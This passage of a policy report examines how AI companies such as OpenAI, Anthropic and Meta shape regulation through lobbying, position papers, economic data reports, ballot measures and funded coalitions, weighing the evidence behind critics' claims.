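How much credit the companies deserve depends on what they gave up by supporting the bill. It passed 110–0 in the House and 52–5 in the Senate, according to the law firm Akerman, so it might well have passed over their objections. But the vote may also have been so lopsided because the two best-known developers didn't object. The audits are fairly mild too. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, a group that helped shape the law, told Dougherty that auditors will check only whether a company follows its own framework. A company could therefore pass every audit and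 still release something dangerous.

Other companies left their trade associations to voice the opposition. Bos (2026) testified for NetChoice, whose members have included Google and Meta, that the audit rule created an "impossible compliance obligation" (*Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). TechNet told legislators that auditors would have to make very subjective judgments because no national standards existed. These are serious objections, and Anthropic had raised similar ones about audits in SB 1047. But when an association makes them, outsiders cannot tell which members agree, and a member can benefit from the lobbying without having to defend it.

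### The campaign for preemption

OpenAI supported state laws even though it had recently asked the federal government to override them. In early 2025 the White House invited comments on its upcoming AI Action Plan, and the three largest American developers of closed models asked for rather different things.

| Company | State laws | Other main requests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Relief from state rules for companies that work voluntarily with the federal government | A right to train on copyrighted material; export policies that spread American AI |
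| Google | Federal preemption of state rules on frontier models | Copyright exceptions for training; less burdensome export controls |
| Anthropic | No request for preemption | Government testing of models for national security risks; tighter export controls on chips |

OpenAI's March 2025 submission is the hardest document to reconcile with Altman's testimony. In 2023 he wanted an agency that could stop a company from operating a powerful model. In the submission, OpenAI asked for a voluntary partnership and, in exchange, protection from hundreds of state bills. It justified the change mainly by competition with China, arguing that American companies should not have to carry burdens that Chinese ones could avoid. A company may revise its views when the competition gets closer. By then it was also clear that the new administration wanted less regulation, and a request for licensing would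 probably have failed.

The final plan, published in July 2025, directed federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some kinds of funding. It didn't preempt state laws. Preemption generally requires an act of Congress, and the Senate had just voted 99–1 to remove the House's ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly opposed the ban and proposed a federal transparency standard instead, so in this case Anthropic's public statements agreed with its submission.

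President Trump tried again in December 2025 with an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. The order could discourage states but could not repeal their laws, and Illinois passed SB 315 five months later. By July 2026, Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) described the three state laws as "essentially a national framework". Neither the House nor the Senate draft that would override state laws had passed by the start of December 2026.

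OpenAI has an explanation for supporting both preemption and state laws. Caitlin Niedermeyer, who works on its policy team, told an Illinois Senate committee in April that the federal government was still best placed to lead on safety, but that Illinois, California and New York could create a "de facto national direction of travel" by aligning their laws. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the three laws now have nearly identical definitions and requirements. By this explanation, OpenAI has always wanted one set of rules and will accept it from the states if Congress doesn't pass one.

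A preference for a single set of rules would explain most of what OpenAI did after the veto of SB 1047, including its request that California accept compliance with the EU code. It explains the 2024 letter less well, because OpenAI argued there that states should not regulate frontier safety at all. It also leaves open how strict the single set of rules should be. The best test of OpenAI's support for audits will be whether it backs a federal law that overrides the Illinois audit requirement without replacing it.

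## Policy papers, essays and data reports published by the companies

In April 2026, while its staff were testifying on bills in Illinois, OpenAI published a plan for remaking the American economy. Policy papers, essays and data reports address broader questions than a letter to a legislator, which usually deals with one bill. They discuss, for example, how many jobs AI will eliminate and what governments should do about it, so they can affect how lawmakers see a problem before anyone has drafted a bill.

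### OpenAI's industrial policy paper

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) offers ideas for a world with superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the smartest people. *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a 'New Deal'* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company's global affairs team, which also handles its lobbying, wrote the 13-page paper. But a newsletter summary, OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, credits the company's "policy and researcher teams". The paper names no authors, so readers can't tell how much the researchers contributed.

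The document is a position paper. It lists proposals with short arguments for them and includes no dataset or method for an outsider to check.

Several of the twenty ideas would cost AI companies money. Taxes would shift from wages toward capital and AI-driven gains, a public wealth fund would give every citizen a share in AI's growth, and the few models that threaten national security would need audits before and after release. Some ideas would bring OpenAI customers, such as a "right to AI" that treats access to the technology as essential infrastructure, or electricity, such as public-private partnerships to expand the power grid. Others, such as benefits that follow workers from job to job, would have no obvious effect on OpenAI's profits.

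The ideas that would cost money are vague. *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* gives no tax rate and no size for the fund, and it leaves policymakers and AI companies to "work together to determine how to best seed the Fund". OpenAI calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". The company is fairly open about its interest, warning that the gains from AI could end up concentrated in "firms like OpenAI", but it doesn't say how much it would pay.

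Journalists mostly recognized the paper as a policy proposal. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) described it as "a set of policy recommendations". Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* found it more visionary than anything policymakers had produced, but warned that such proposals tend to serve the companies that make them. The writer Eryk Salvaggio coined a term for it in the title of his critique, *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial* (2026), and pointed out that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public.

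The dispute was more about whether OpenAI meant what the paper said than about whether the paper was research. Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser, told Goldman that she had heard all of it in the Senate's AI forums in 2023 and that the hard part was building "real mechanisms". Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, thought the paper was a real improvement on OpenAI's earlier ones and liked its suggestions on audits and incident reports. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, thought that OpenAI was proposing changes too large to happen without a hard political fight, and that this made the paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism".

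Leicht's charge can be tested, because a company that means what it proposes should lobby for it. In a New York Times essay, *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?*, Sun (2026) reports that OpenAI declined to name any specific legislation it supported. Google, by contrast, had endorsed fifteen bills on AI and the workforce, though bills on assessment and education would cost it much less than a new tax. OpenAI did tell Sun that it had talked to members of Congress and the Trump administration about contributing to a public wealth fund.

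By July, OpenAI was in early talks about giving the US government a 5 percent stake in the company, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). That is much more than a publicity exercise would require. But it differs somewhat from the paper's proposal, in which every citizen would hold a stake. An administration that owns part of a company also has a financial reason to regulate it gently.

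OpenAI backed the Illinois law that requires the audits, which is the best evidence that it meant at least some of the paper. Before Illinois passed that law, Nemitz (2026), a former European Commission official, criticized the paper in *The Doublespeak in OpenAI’s ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’*. He contrasts it with OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 and its lobbying in Europe, and concludes that the paper is "corporate diplomacy". He is right that it omits antitrust enforcement and any duty to disclose how much energy and water data centers use. But some of his evidence concerns lobbying by Microsoft, not OpenAI. He also suspects that OpenAI wants audits because only rich companies could afford them. If opposing safety rules and supporting them both count as signs of bad faith, no position OpenAI takes on those rules could show good faith.

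OpenAI then paid other people to work on its ideas, offering grants of up to $100,000 plus credits for using its models. It received more than 400 responses to the paper, and in August it announced 14 grants to outside organizations. *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* describes their work as "testing, challenging, and building on" the proposals. Grantees may well disagree with OpenAI, but even a critical study will start from questions the company chose. Lucia Velasco, a former head of AI policy at a United Nations office, told Goldman that the paper deserved to be taken seriously, but that she wanted to make sure the conversation "does not end with the same company that started it".

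### Essays by Altman and Amodei

In "Moore's Law for Everything", a 2021 post on his personal website, Sam Altman predicted that AI would shift power from labor to capital and leave most people worse off unless policy changed. He proposed an annual tax of 2.5 percent on the market value of large companies, payable in shares, and on the value of private land. The proceeds would go to every adult, and he estimated that after ten years each would receive about $13,500 a year.

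Anyone can check his calculation. He valued American companies at $50 trillion and land at $30 trillion, and assumed that both would double in value in a decade. A 2.5 percent tax on the resulting $160 trillion would raise $4 trillion, or $16,000 for each of 250 million adults. His figure was lower because the tax would reduce the value of the companies and land. If they didn't grow in value, the payment would be about half as large.

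The essay is useful because an economist could dispute every one of these numbers. OpenAI's 2026 paper presents much the same idea without numbers, possibly because a tax on OpenAI was hypothetical in 2021 and Congress might now pass one. Steven Adler, a former member of OpenAI's safety team who gave Altman comments on the early proposals, told Sun he hoped the company would "fight for these prosocial ideas with policymakers".

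Dario Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay of roughly 20,000 words, on his own website in January 2026. It covers terrorism, dictatorship, mass unemployment and AI systems that escape control. Amodei warns that AI could create an "underclass" of unemployed or very badly paid people, beginning with those of lower intellectual ability and spreading as the technology improves. He asks for tighter controls on advanced chip exports to China, laws that make developers disclose their safety practices, and, later, progressive taxation.

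Amodei's essay is an argument and isn't based on a dataset. He discloses his interest by signing it, and he goes further than most executives would by listing AI companies among the dangers, which he calls "somewhat awkward" for the head of one to do. Still, some of his requests would help Anthropic. Chip controls would slow its Chinese competitors, and a disclosure law would require rivals to do what Anthropic already does voluntarily. But the progressive tax he also requests would cost him a great deal personally.

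His best-known claim is that half of entry-level white-collar jobs may disappear by 2030. He has repeated it in many interviews, and journalists and lawmakers take it seriously because of his position. But he can't judge from his inside knowledge of AI models how fast hospitals or insurers will change the way they work, and unlike Altman, he hasn't published a calculation that others could check.

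Both companies have been slow to lobby for their leaders' views on redistribution. In October 2025, Anthropic published a list of possible economic policies, from training grants to taxes on AI use, without endorsing them. When Sun asked Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, whether the company would lobby for the redistribution he favored, Clark described policy advocacy as "the end of a very, very long chain of work".

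### What the data reports measure

In the same month as its policy paper, OpenAI released a study of which American jobs AI puts at risk. Alex Martin Richmond, a labor economist at the company, wrote the study, and Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, wrote the introduction. Economists often measure how many of a job's tasks AI could do, which they call the job's "exposure". Richmond argued that exposure alone can't predict which jobs will disappear soon, so she added other factors. She concluded that 18 percent of US jobs are at relatively higher risk in the near term, and that even these are more likely to change or expand than to disappear.

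The press treated this as research. National Review's *A More Nuanced Analysis of AI's Effect on Jobs* called it "an insightful new paper from OpenAI's research group". A news story on Morningstar reported that "just 18%" of jobs were at higher risk, under a headline beginning "Even OpenAI's top economist". The word "even" implies that people would expect OpenAI to exaggerate job losses. That may be true when it is talking to investors, but when lawmakers are considering new taxes and rules, a company has an obvious reason to find that the losses will be small. Eighteen percent of American jobs is nearly 30 million, which another writer could have presented as alarming.

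OpenAI's study *The AI jobs transition framework* may be entirely right, but it is closer to the policy campaign than its form suggests. It directs readers to the industrial policy paper as one of the ways the company is helping, so a lawmaker who starts with the data soon reaches the proposals.

OpenAI also gives customers a different impression of how AI could affect work. Its GDPval benchmark compares models with professionals in 44 occupations, and Tejal Patwardhan, who leads the company's frontier evaluations, told Sun that models now had a win rate of over 80 percent. Both figures can be right, since a model can beat an accountant on a test without any firm dismissing its accountants. But the win rate helps sell the product, while the other figure reassures people who worry about it, so a reader who has seen only one is missing important information.

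Figures also lose their qualifications when others repeat them. Gizmodo reported an OpenAI finding that AI "could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day". OpenAI got this figure by asking employees of businesses that pay for ChatGPT to estimate their own time savings. Those workers are not average, and people are bad at judging how much time a tool saves them.

Anthropic's main data report, the Economic Index, has a clearer method. For the first edition, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) took more than four million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and had Claude itself match them to tasks on a US government list of what each occupation involves. Software development and writing accounted for nearly half of the use. In about 57 percent of cases, Claude seemed to be working with the user, and in 43 percent the user handed over the task. In a later edition, businesses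 that connect Claude to their own software handed over the task in 77 percent of cases.

Anthropic lets anyone download the resulting tables, so outsiders can redo the calculations. But they can't check whether Claude labeled the conversations correctly, because Anthropic keeps the conversations private, as its users would want. The sample covers only Claude users, many of whom are programmers.

Handa and colleagues found that for about 36 percent of occupations, at least a quarter of the tasks appeared in conversations with Claude. This result is easy to misread as showing that people in those occupations were using Claude, but other users' conversations count too. For example, a tenant who asks about a lease can add to the count for lawyers.

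The index contains no policy recommendations, but it gives Anthropic influence over what counts as evidence about AI and jobs. Official statistics would be the natural check on the index.

In March 2026, Anthropic put its economics, societal impact and frontier safety teams into a new Anthropic Institute, which Clark leads. The institute is part of the company, though its name might suggest a think tank. Anton Korinek, who co-wrote the 2023 Brookings paper on market concentration, is now affiliated with it. The institute offers an online model of the economy that shows how different assumptions about AI change outcomes for workers. Its economists attach no probabilities to the scenarios, which is honest but also means that events can't easily prove the model wrong. A lawmaker can use the model to see what would follow if AI automated most office tasks, but not whether that is likely.

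### Where one of Meta's numbers came from

Meta commissioned *The Economic and Workforce Impacts of Open Source AI* (2025) from the Linux Foundation, and the report names Meta as its sponsor. Anna Hermansen and Cailean Osborne wrote it by reviewing existing studies and surveys. Meta is also a member of the foundation and gave it control of PyTorch, a popular set of tools for building AI, in 2022. Meta said the report showed that open source AI is a catalyst for economic growth. A review of mostly descriptive studies can't really show that, but the claim is useful to Meta, which wants governments to leave open models alone.

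In the report, Hermansen and Osborne cite a striking estimate that companies would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software if open source software did not exist. The estimate comes from *The Value of Open Source Software*, a 2024 paper by the economists Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou. Meta didn't pay for it, and the research behind it is serious. Part of the data came from a census of open source software that Harvard researchers ran with the Linux Foundation.

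The calculation has four steps:

1. Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou listed widely used open source programs and estimated how many companies use each one.
2. They used the length of each program and programmers' wages to estimate the cost of writing it from scratch. Writing every program once would cost $4.15 billion.
3. They assumed that every company would have to write its own copy of every program it uses. This raises the cost to $8.8 trillion.
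4. They added the $3.4 trillion that companies already spend on software. The total, $12.2 trillion, is roughly 3.5 times current spending.

The estimate depends almost entirely on the third step. If open source software vanished, a few firms would write a web server and sell it to the rest, rather than every company writing its own. If companies could share a single rewrite at cost, their software spending would rise by about a tenth of one percent. The true cost would be somewhere between that and the cost of every company writing its own, because the sellers would charge a markup, but the economists' method can't show where. The cost in the third step also falls to $2.6 trillion with low-wage programmers and rises to $13.2 trillion with American ones, so the final multiple could be anything from about 1.8 to 4.9.

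The estimate also concerns ordinary software, not AI models. A company that lost access to Meta's free models would almost certainly rent one from a competitor instead of training its own. Lawmakers need to know how much more renting would cost, which the 3.5 figure does not measure. It took two steps to turn a careful estimate of one thing into an argument about another, and neither required anyone to misreport a number.

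### What former OpenAI staff say is missing

Several people who worked at OpenAI have complained about what the company doesn't publish. Miles Brundage, who led its AGI Readiness team, did so under his own name when he left in October 2024. He wrote that he accepted the need for some limits on what employees could publish, but that for him "the constraints have become too much". OpenAI then broke up his team, as Fortune (2024) reported, and its economic researchers moved under Chatterji.

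In December 2025, WIRED reported, citing four unnamed people, that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms and that this had contributed to the departure of at least two members of its economics team. One of them, the economist Tom Cunningham, described in a parting message to colleagues a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for the company. WIRED learned of the message from anonymous sources, and Cunningham declined to comment. According to WIRED, Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, so the same executive oversaw the economists' work and the company's lobbying.

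OpenAI's answer is better documented than the complaint because WIRED obtained a copy. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, wrote to staff that he didn't want the company to avoid hard subjects. But he said OpenAI was "not just a research institution" and, because it was putting AI into the world, should build solutions as well as raise problems. A spokesperson said the economics team studied disruption as well as benefits.

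Sun's essay, published in April 2026, added details. She wrote that Lehane and his team "appeared to deprioritize" five kinds of research that could have produced unflattering results:

- the environmental impact of AI
- the gender gap in who uses ChatGPT
- the gap between cities and rural areas
- how ChatGPT guides people's career decisions
- long-run economic forecasts

She attributes this to "multiple sources", none of them named. The most damaging claim comes from a single anonymous employee, who said that whenever someone wrote a paper about a negative aspect of AI, Lehane would refuse to release anything about the problem until the company had a solution. Lehane told Sun on the record that he wanted economists who would inform policy, not do "niche" academic work. "We want to do applied physics, not theoretical physics," he said.

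Sun (2026) reports in *Notes on AI, Labor, and China* that she interviewed more than 50 people over two and a half months, and her account fits WIRED's. The two may share sources, though, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Kwon's memo is stronger evidence. He rejected the idea that OpenAI should keep quiet about problems but wanted solutions to go with them, which is a milder version of what the employee attributed to Lehane. In his own answer, Lehane conceded that he steered the economists toward some kinds of work and away from others.

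His defense is reasonable for one of the five subjects, since long-run forecasts about a technology this new are mostly guesswork. It is harder to justify treating the environmental impact of data centers as theoretical physics, since legislators are already fighting over it.

The accusation has also become stronger as others have repeated it. In the newsletter *AI Politics 13*, Saunders writes of "killed studies" and infers that OpenAI produced long-run forecasts and chose not to publish them. But Sun doesn't report that OpenAI had finished any of the five projects, or what they would have found. This matters because if the studies weren't completed, OpenAI may have no findings to withhold.

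*How People Use ChatGPT*, published by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues in September 2025, classified users by whether their first names were typically masculine or feminine. The share with feminine names rose from 37 percent in January 2024 to 52 percent in July 2025. OpenAI released this study, so Saunders is wrong to suggest that the company has kept the gender breakdown of ChatGPT users from the public. The study showed that the gender gap had closed, and OpenAI's economists reportedly found it harder to do further work on the subject. This is consistent with either selective publication or a manager thinking the question had been answered.

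Sun noticed something similar in her interviews across the industry. Her sources were much more worried about jobs in private, but "suddenly became optimists once I turned on the mic". The public record therefore probably understates how worried these people are, though private fears aren't data and people who work at AI companies may overrate what AI will do.

### OpenAI's Economic Research Exchange

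In June 2026, OpenAI invited outside economists to propose research projects using some of its data (OpenAI, 2026). Its Economic Research Exchange would pay each project $25,000, plus $7,500 a month for a research assistant, or $115,000 for a one-year project. Under a confidentiality agreement, researchers can use approved data about how people use OpenAI's products, but not the conversations themselves.

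The program covers some of the subjects that Lehane's team had reportedly neglected.

| Research that Sun's sources said had low priority | Closest question in the call for proposals |
|---|---|
| Environmental impact | None |
| Gender gap in ChatGPT use | Who is not benefiting from AI, and why? |
| Gap between cities and rural areas | Who is not benefiting from AI, and why? |
| ChatGPT's effect on career decisions | How does exposure to AI change students' career preparation? |
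| Long-run forecasts | None, and projects last at most a year |

OpenAI adds that its list is not exhaustive. It also asks about job displacement and whether AI concentrates market power, and honest answers to either question could embarrass the company. Its economists make a similar case for themselves in *The “How” and “Why”*, where they say that their subjects include layoffs and the distribution of economic power, and that they are a small team that can't cover everything.

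The rules on publication are less reassuring. Researchers "retain independence in study design and analysis", but they must share interim findings and go through an "agreed OpenAI review path" before they publish. OpenAI says it will review for accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". The first three are normal for confidential data, but the last could mean anything from adding a sentence about the sample to months of argument over an unwelcome result. The call for proposals doesn't specify what happens if the two sides disagree. A project can also meet its obligations by producing a memo that need not be made public.

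OpenAI also chooses which projects to fund, partly by how relevant they are to its team's priorities. A company could avoid a subject by not funding research on it, even if it never interfered with the findings of the work it did fund.

The call describes its terms as preliminary, so the contracts that researchers eventually signed may be better or worse. OpenAI named its first group of researchers in August, and the shortest projects take two to six months, so it is too early to judge the program by its results. A few papers that OpenAI plainly dislikes would be better evidence of the program's independence than any wording in the terms.

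### When companies publish bad news about themselves

AI companies sometimes publish findings that reflect badly on their own products. In January 2026, Anthropic, which counts programmers among its most important customers, released an experiment by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, who asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to learn an unfamiliar programming tool. Those who could use an AI assistant finished about two minutes faster, a difference small enough to be due to chance. On a quiz afterward, they scored 50 percent, while those who had worked without AI scored 67 percent.

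That same month, Anthropic published a study of conversations in which people handed personal decisions to Claude. Such cases were rare but increasing. Some users regretted letting Claude decide, including one who told it, "You made me do stupid things."

OpenAI has also published unflattering research. In March 2025, it and the MIT Media Lab published a four-week trial with nearly 1,000 people, in which the heaviest users of ChatGPT were lonelier and more dependent on it, though lonely people may simply use it more. Lehane had joined OpenAI almost a year earlier, so he had not blocked all unflattering research. But this study was about emotional well-being, and insiders had complained mainly about the handling of economic research.

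Sun thinks Anthropic's researchers are less afraid than OpenAI's to report bad results. Saunders agrees but adds that Anthropic's brand is partly built on reporting them. A business choosing between AI suppliers may trust the one that admits its faults. Warnings also support the case for the testing agency and disclosure rules that Anthropic wants, so a frightening result can help the company's lobbying even if it hurts Claude's image.

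This objection is right about motives, but it does little to discredit any particular finding. The engineers in Shen and Tamkin's study learned less, regardless of what Anthropic hoped to gain by publishing that result. The objection matters more for what Anthropic leaves out. A company with a reputation for candor about danger has less reason to hide dangers than to neglect research showing that a risk is smaller than it had claimed, or that a rule it supports would cost a lot and achieve little.

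Anthropic has published some of this less convenient evidence, at least on jobs. In March 2026, its economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory reported no systematic rise in unemployment since late 2022 among the workers most exposed to AI, and only tentative evidence that employers were hiring fewer young people for exposed jobs. Amodei had spent much of the previous year warning of mass job losses. The study doesn't refute his forecast, which was about the years to come, but a company that published only what suited its chief executive's message would have had good reason to withhold the study.

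A critic could see a selfish motive here too, because low unemployment makes Claude easier to sell. A determined critic could find such a motive in almost any result, since AI companies gain from seeming powerful and from seeming harmless. The skills experiment is harder to attribute to self-interest, because it made Claude look less useful and would not have supported any law Anthropic was asking for.

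## Coalitions, think tanks and authors with hidden or unclear funding

Besides the companies themselves, lawmakers hear from coalitions, think tanks and professors, and it can be hard to tell who pays them. Critics tend to call every such tie hidden funding, but three different things can be wrong:

- The funding is hidden, so outsiders can't find out who paid.
- The funder's name is in a public record, but the people the group wants to persuade never see it.
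- The funder controls the content, by deciding what people write or whether they may publish it.

Any of these can happen without the others. A think tank with secret donors may still be free to decide what it writes, and a company can control the entire text of a study that openly carries its logo.

### Two ballot measures become one

In October 2025, Governor Newsom vetoed a California bill to restrict children's access to AI chatbots. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, had co-sponsored the bill, and lobbyists for OpenAI and other tech groups had opposed it, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*.

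Common Sense Media turned to voters instead, and on October 22 its chief executive, Jim Steyer, filed a ballot initiative that would keep minors away from certain chatbots, ban smartphones during the school day and set damages for harm that chatbots cause (Ballotpedia, 2025). On December 5, lawyer Thomas Hiltachk filed a rival initiative on OpenAI's behalf, according to Ballotpedia's *California AI Companion Chatbot Regulations Initiative (2026)*.

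OpenAI's initiative could have cancelled a stricter one even if voters approved both, because under the terms of both measures, the one with more "yes" votes would win (CalMatters, 2026). It is hard to see what else OpenAI's initiative would have achieved, since it largely repeated a law that Newsom had just signed.

In January 2026, the two sides merged their measures into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. That September, Newsom signed a different measure, Adam's Law, named for a California teenager who died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT.

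| Proposal | Main provisions |
|---|---|
| Common Sense Media's initiative, October 2025 | No sexually explicit chatbots for minors; no smartphones at school; damages for harm |
| OpenAI's initiative, December 2025 | A protocol for users who talk about suicide; regular reminders that the chatbot is an AI |
| Merged initiative, January 2026 | Age estimation, parental controls and independent audits; no advertising that targets children; enforcement by the attorney general |
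| Adam's Law, September 2026 | Age checks, parental controls, audits and limits on advertising; liability for companies that don't take reasonable measures against several kinds of harmful output |

In the merger, OpenAI accepted audits and an advertising ban that its own initiative lacked, and Common Sense Media dropped the phone ban and the ban on sexually explicit chatbots.

The measure's text favored OpenAI more than its publicity suggested. The *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), which the law firm Bell, McAndrews & Hiltachk filed with the state, requires companies to assess and reduce risks of "severe harm" to children, defined as significant physical injury from suicide, self-harm or threats of violence. Two California advocacy groups, CITED and Tech Oversight California, warned lawmakers that this definition ignored emotional distress, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure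 draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*. The definition does omit it, although separate clauses cover emotional dependence and content that encourages eating disorders. CITED also worried that legislators would need a two-thirds vote to change the measure once voters approved it.

Common Sense Media (2026) and OpenAI announced that the measure would stop AI systems from simulating romantic relationships with children. The filed text restricts romantic role-play only if it is sexually explicit, instructs the child to engage in sexual conduct, or materially interferes with the child's real relationships.

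The announcement also credits Common Sense Media with writing the measure, but it was formally an amendment to OpenAI's own initiative. This is probably why EPIC (2026), a privacy group, and its allies wrote to OpenAI in March to ask for its withdrawal. They argued that the measure would limit families' ability to sue, at a time when at least seven families were suing OpenAI over teenagers' suicides and hospitalizations.

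### What the coalition's emails left out

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, told KQED that the company wanted Common Sense Media as a partner because it had credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents. OpenAI pledged $10 million to promote the measure, according to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*, which cites a Wall Street Journal report.

The money went through an election committee, the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition. On January 22, Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, signed the state form that identifies OpenAI as a sponsor. The form lists the coalition's address as the Sacramento suite that Hiltachk's law firm uses. The coalition's full name is too long for the box and cuts off partway through the second sponsor, at "Child Safety A". The form doesn't show how much OpenAI gave the coalition.

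In April, the San Francisco Standard reported that the coalition's February emails to child safety groups it was trying to recruit described the initiative as "sponsored by Common Sense". OpenAI's name appeared only in the fine print of an attached flyer, where the law required it. The fullest summary of the Standard's report is in *OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition Around Rules It Stands to Profit* (Zukas, 2026).

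By March the campaign had moved from the ballot to the legislature, and the coalition's public affairs firms were asking groups to endorse principles on AI and child safety. This time the requests didn't mention OpenAI even in fine print, possibly because the rules for ballot campaigns no longer applied. The coalition's homepage and member list didn't mention OpenAI either.

The coalition launched publicly on March 17 with fourteen member organizations. Two resigned after learning of OpenAI's role, and a third member first heard about it from the Standard. Wilkins reports in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding* that Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, learned of OpenAI's role in time and declined to join. An unnamed nonprofit leader would not quite call the emails lies but found them "pretty misleading".

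The emails also named some Assembly members' offices as collaborators, but the members told the Standard they had not spoken to the coalition about any bill. If they are right, the emails may have included a false claim as well as an omission.

Nearly everything the public knows about these emails comes from the Standard. Gizmodo, Wilkins and Zukas retell its report and add little evidence. According to Wilkins's headline, OpenAI was secretly funding the nonprofits' work, but his article describes only requests for their endorsement. Zukas writes for a company that sells VPNs, which people can use to get around age checks, so his employer has an interest in the subject.

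"Secretly" is also too strong a word for OpenAI's role. The company announced its support for the measure jointly with Common Sense Media on January 9, and several news outlets covered it. Two weeks later, O'Leary signed a public form that was filed with the state. Anyone who searched for the measure's name would have quickly found OpenAI. But the nonprofit leaders could still have been unaware of its role, because the February email named a sponsor they already knew and gave them little reason to search.

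Even people who knew OpenAI was involved could misunderstand its role in the coalition. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence* summarizes a local television report in which OpenAI was "joining forces with" the coalition, as if somebody else had started it.

Tom Lyon, a University of Michigan professor who studies corporate political influence, told the Standard that the coalition's website met the "classic definition of astroturfing", meaning a corporate campaign that poses as a grassroots one. That seems fair for the website, but it is less fair for the initiative as a whole, because Common Sense Media, a large and long-established nonprofit, supported it.

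OpenAI did not answer Gizmodo's questions about the coalition, but it hasn't disowned the campaign. In August, *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* (O'Leary, 2026) listed the company's work on the initiative among the things it had done for young people's safety. This is consistent with OpenAI having had nothing to hide, but it doesn't explain why the emails left the company out. The resignations suggest that its name would have put some groups off.

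Gizmodo and Zukas also suggest that Sam Altman could profit from the initiative because he is involved with World, a company that sells age verification. The filed text gives this theory little support. A chatbot company could comply without buying anything from World by estimating ages with its own technology, accepting a signal from an app store or operating system, or applying protective settings when it couldn't determine a user's age. OpenAI had a more obvious interest in the narrow definition of harm and in avoiding new damages payable to families.

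If OpenAI hoped the coalition would get it a weak law, the plan didn't work very well. Adam's Law can make companies liable for failing to take reasonable measures against romantic role-play, excessive flattery, emotional manipulation and content about self-harm. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI negotiated directly with the bill's authors and supported the result. OpenAI said that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved". Anthropic secured an exemption because it doesn't allow users under 18.

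### Paid influencers and an anonymous news site

A suspicious nonprofit could have looked up who sponsored the California coalition, but TikTok viewers have much less chance of finding out who paid for a video.

*The Influence Machine*, a 2026 newsletter article that draws on WIRED's reporting, describes an influencer campaign by Build American AI, a nonprofit funded by the super PAC network Leading the Future. In April a marketing agency offered lifestyle influencers $5,000 per video to talk about AI and China. It looked for women with left-leaning audiences and sent them sample scripts, one of which ended "I'm Team USA!!!" The campaign controlled the content and hid its funding, so viewers would have thought they were hearing a personal opinion.

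The same article describes The Wire by Acutus, a news site that published 94 articles in a few months without naming its editors or owner. Detection software flagged 69 percent of them as entirely machine-written. Such software makes mistakes, but the site's code also contained a button labeled "Generate Story Draft". The investigator Tyler Johnston traced the site to political consulting firms connected to Leading the Future's network. This doesn't establish that the network paid for the site, because consulting firms have many clients.

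Donor lists can miss other kinds of involvement. OpenAI is not among Leading the Future's donors, but the newsletter Transformer reported that the network's founders had input from Lehane and modeled it on a cryptocurrency super PAC he had started. OpenAI replied that Lehane was not involved in the network's legal strategy, which does not rule out other involvement.

### Donors to groups that favor regulation

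Public First Action, which campaigns for binding rules on frontier developers, also has donors the public can't identify. Anthropic has disclosed its gifts, which made up $20 million of the $80 million the group said it had raised by the end of June 2026. As much as $60 million may have come from other donors.

The secrecy matters more because Public First Action could not spend Anthropic's first gift on elections, so the money it passed to its super PACs had to come from other donors. *The Influence Machine* puts the amount at $5.5 million or more, all from undisclosed donors. Public First Action lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue, but a voter who looked up who paid for one of those super PACs' ads could trace the money only as far as Public First Action itself.

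Leading the Future is more open about its largest donors because super PACs have to name them. Its affiliate, Build American AI, does not have to name its donors. Each network therefore has both public and undisclosed donors, so neither is in a strong position to criticize the other over disclosure.

Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until 2025, has funded much of the research on the dangers of advanced AI. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In 2019 it gave $55 million to start Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Politico reported in 2023 that the think tank RAND had received more than $15 million from the grantmaker that year and had helped shape President Biden's executive order on AI.

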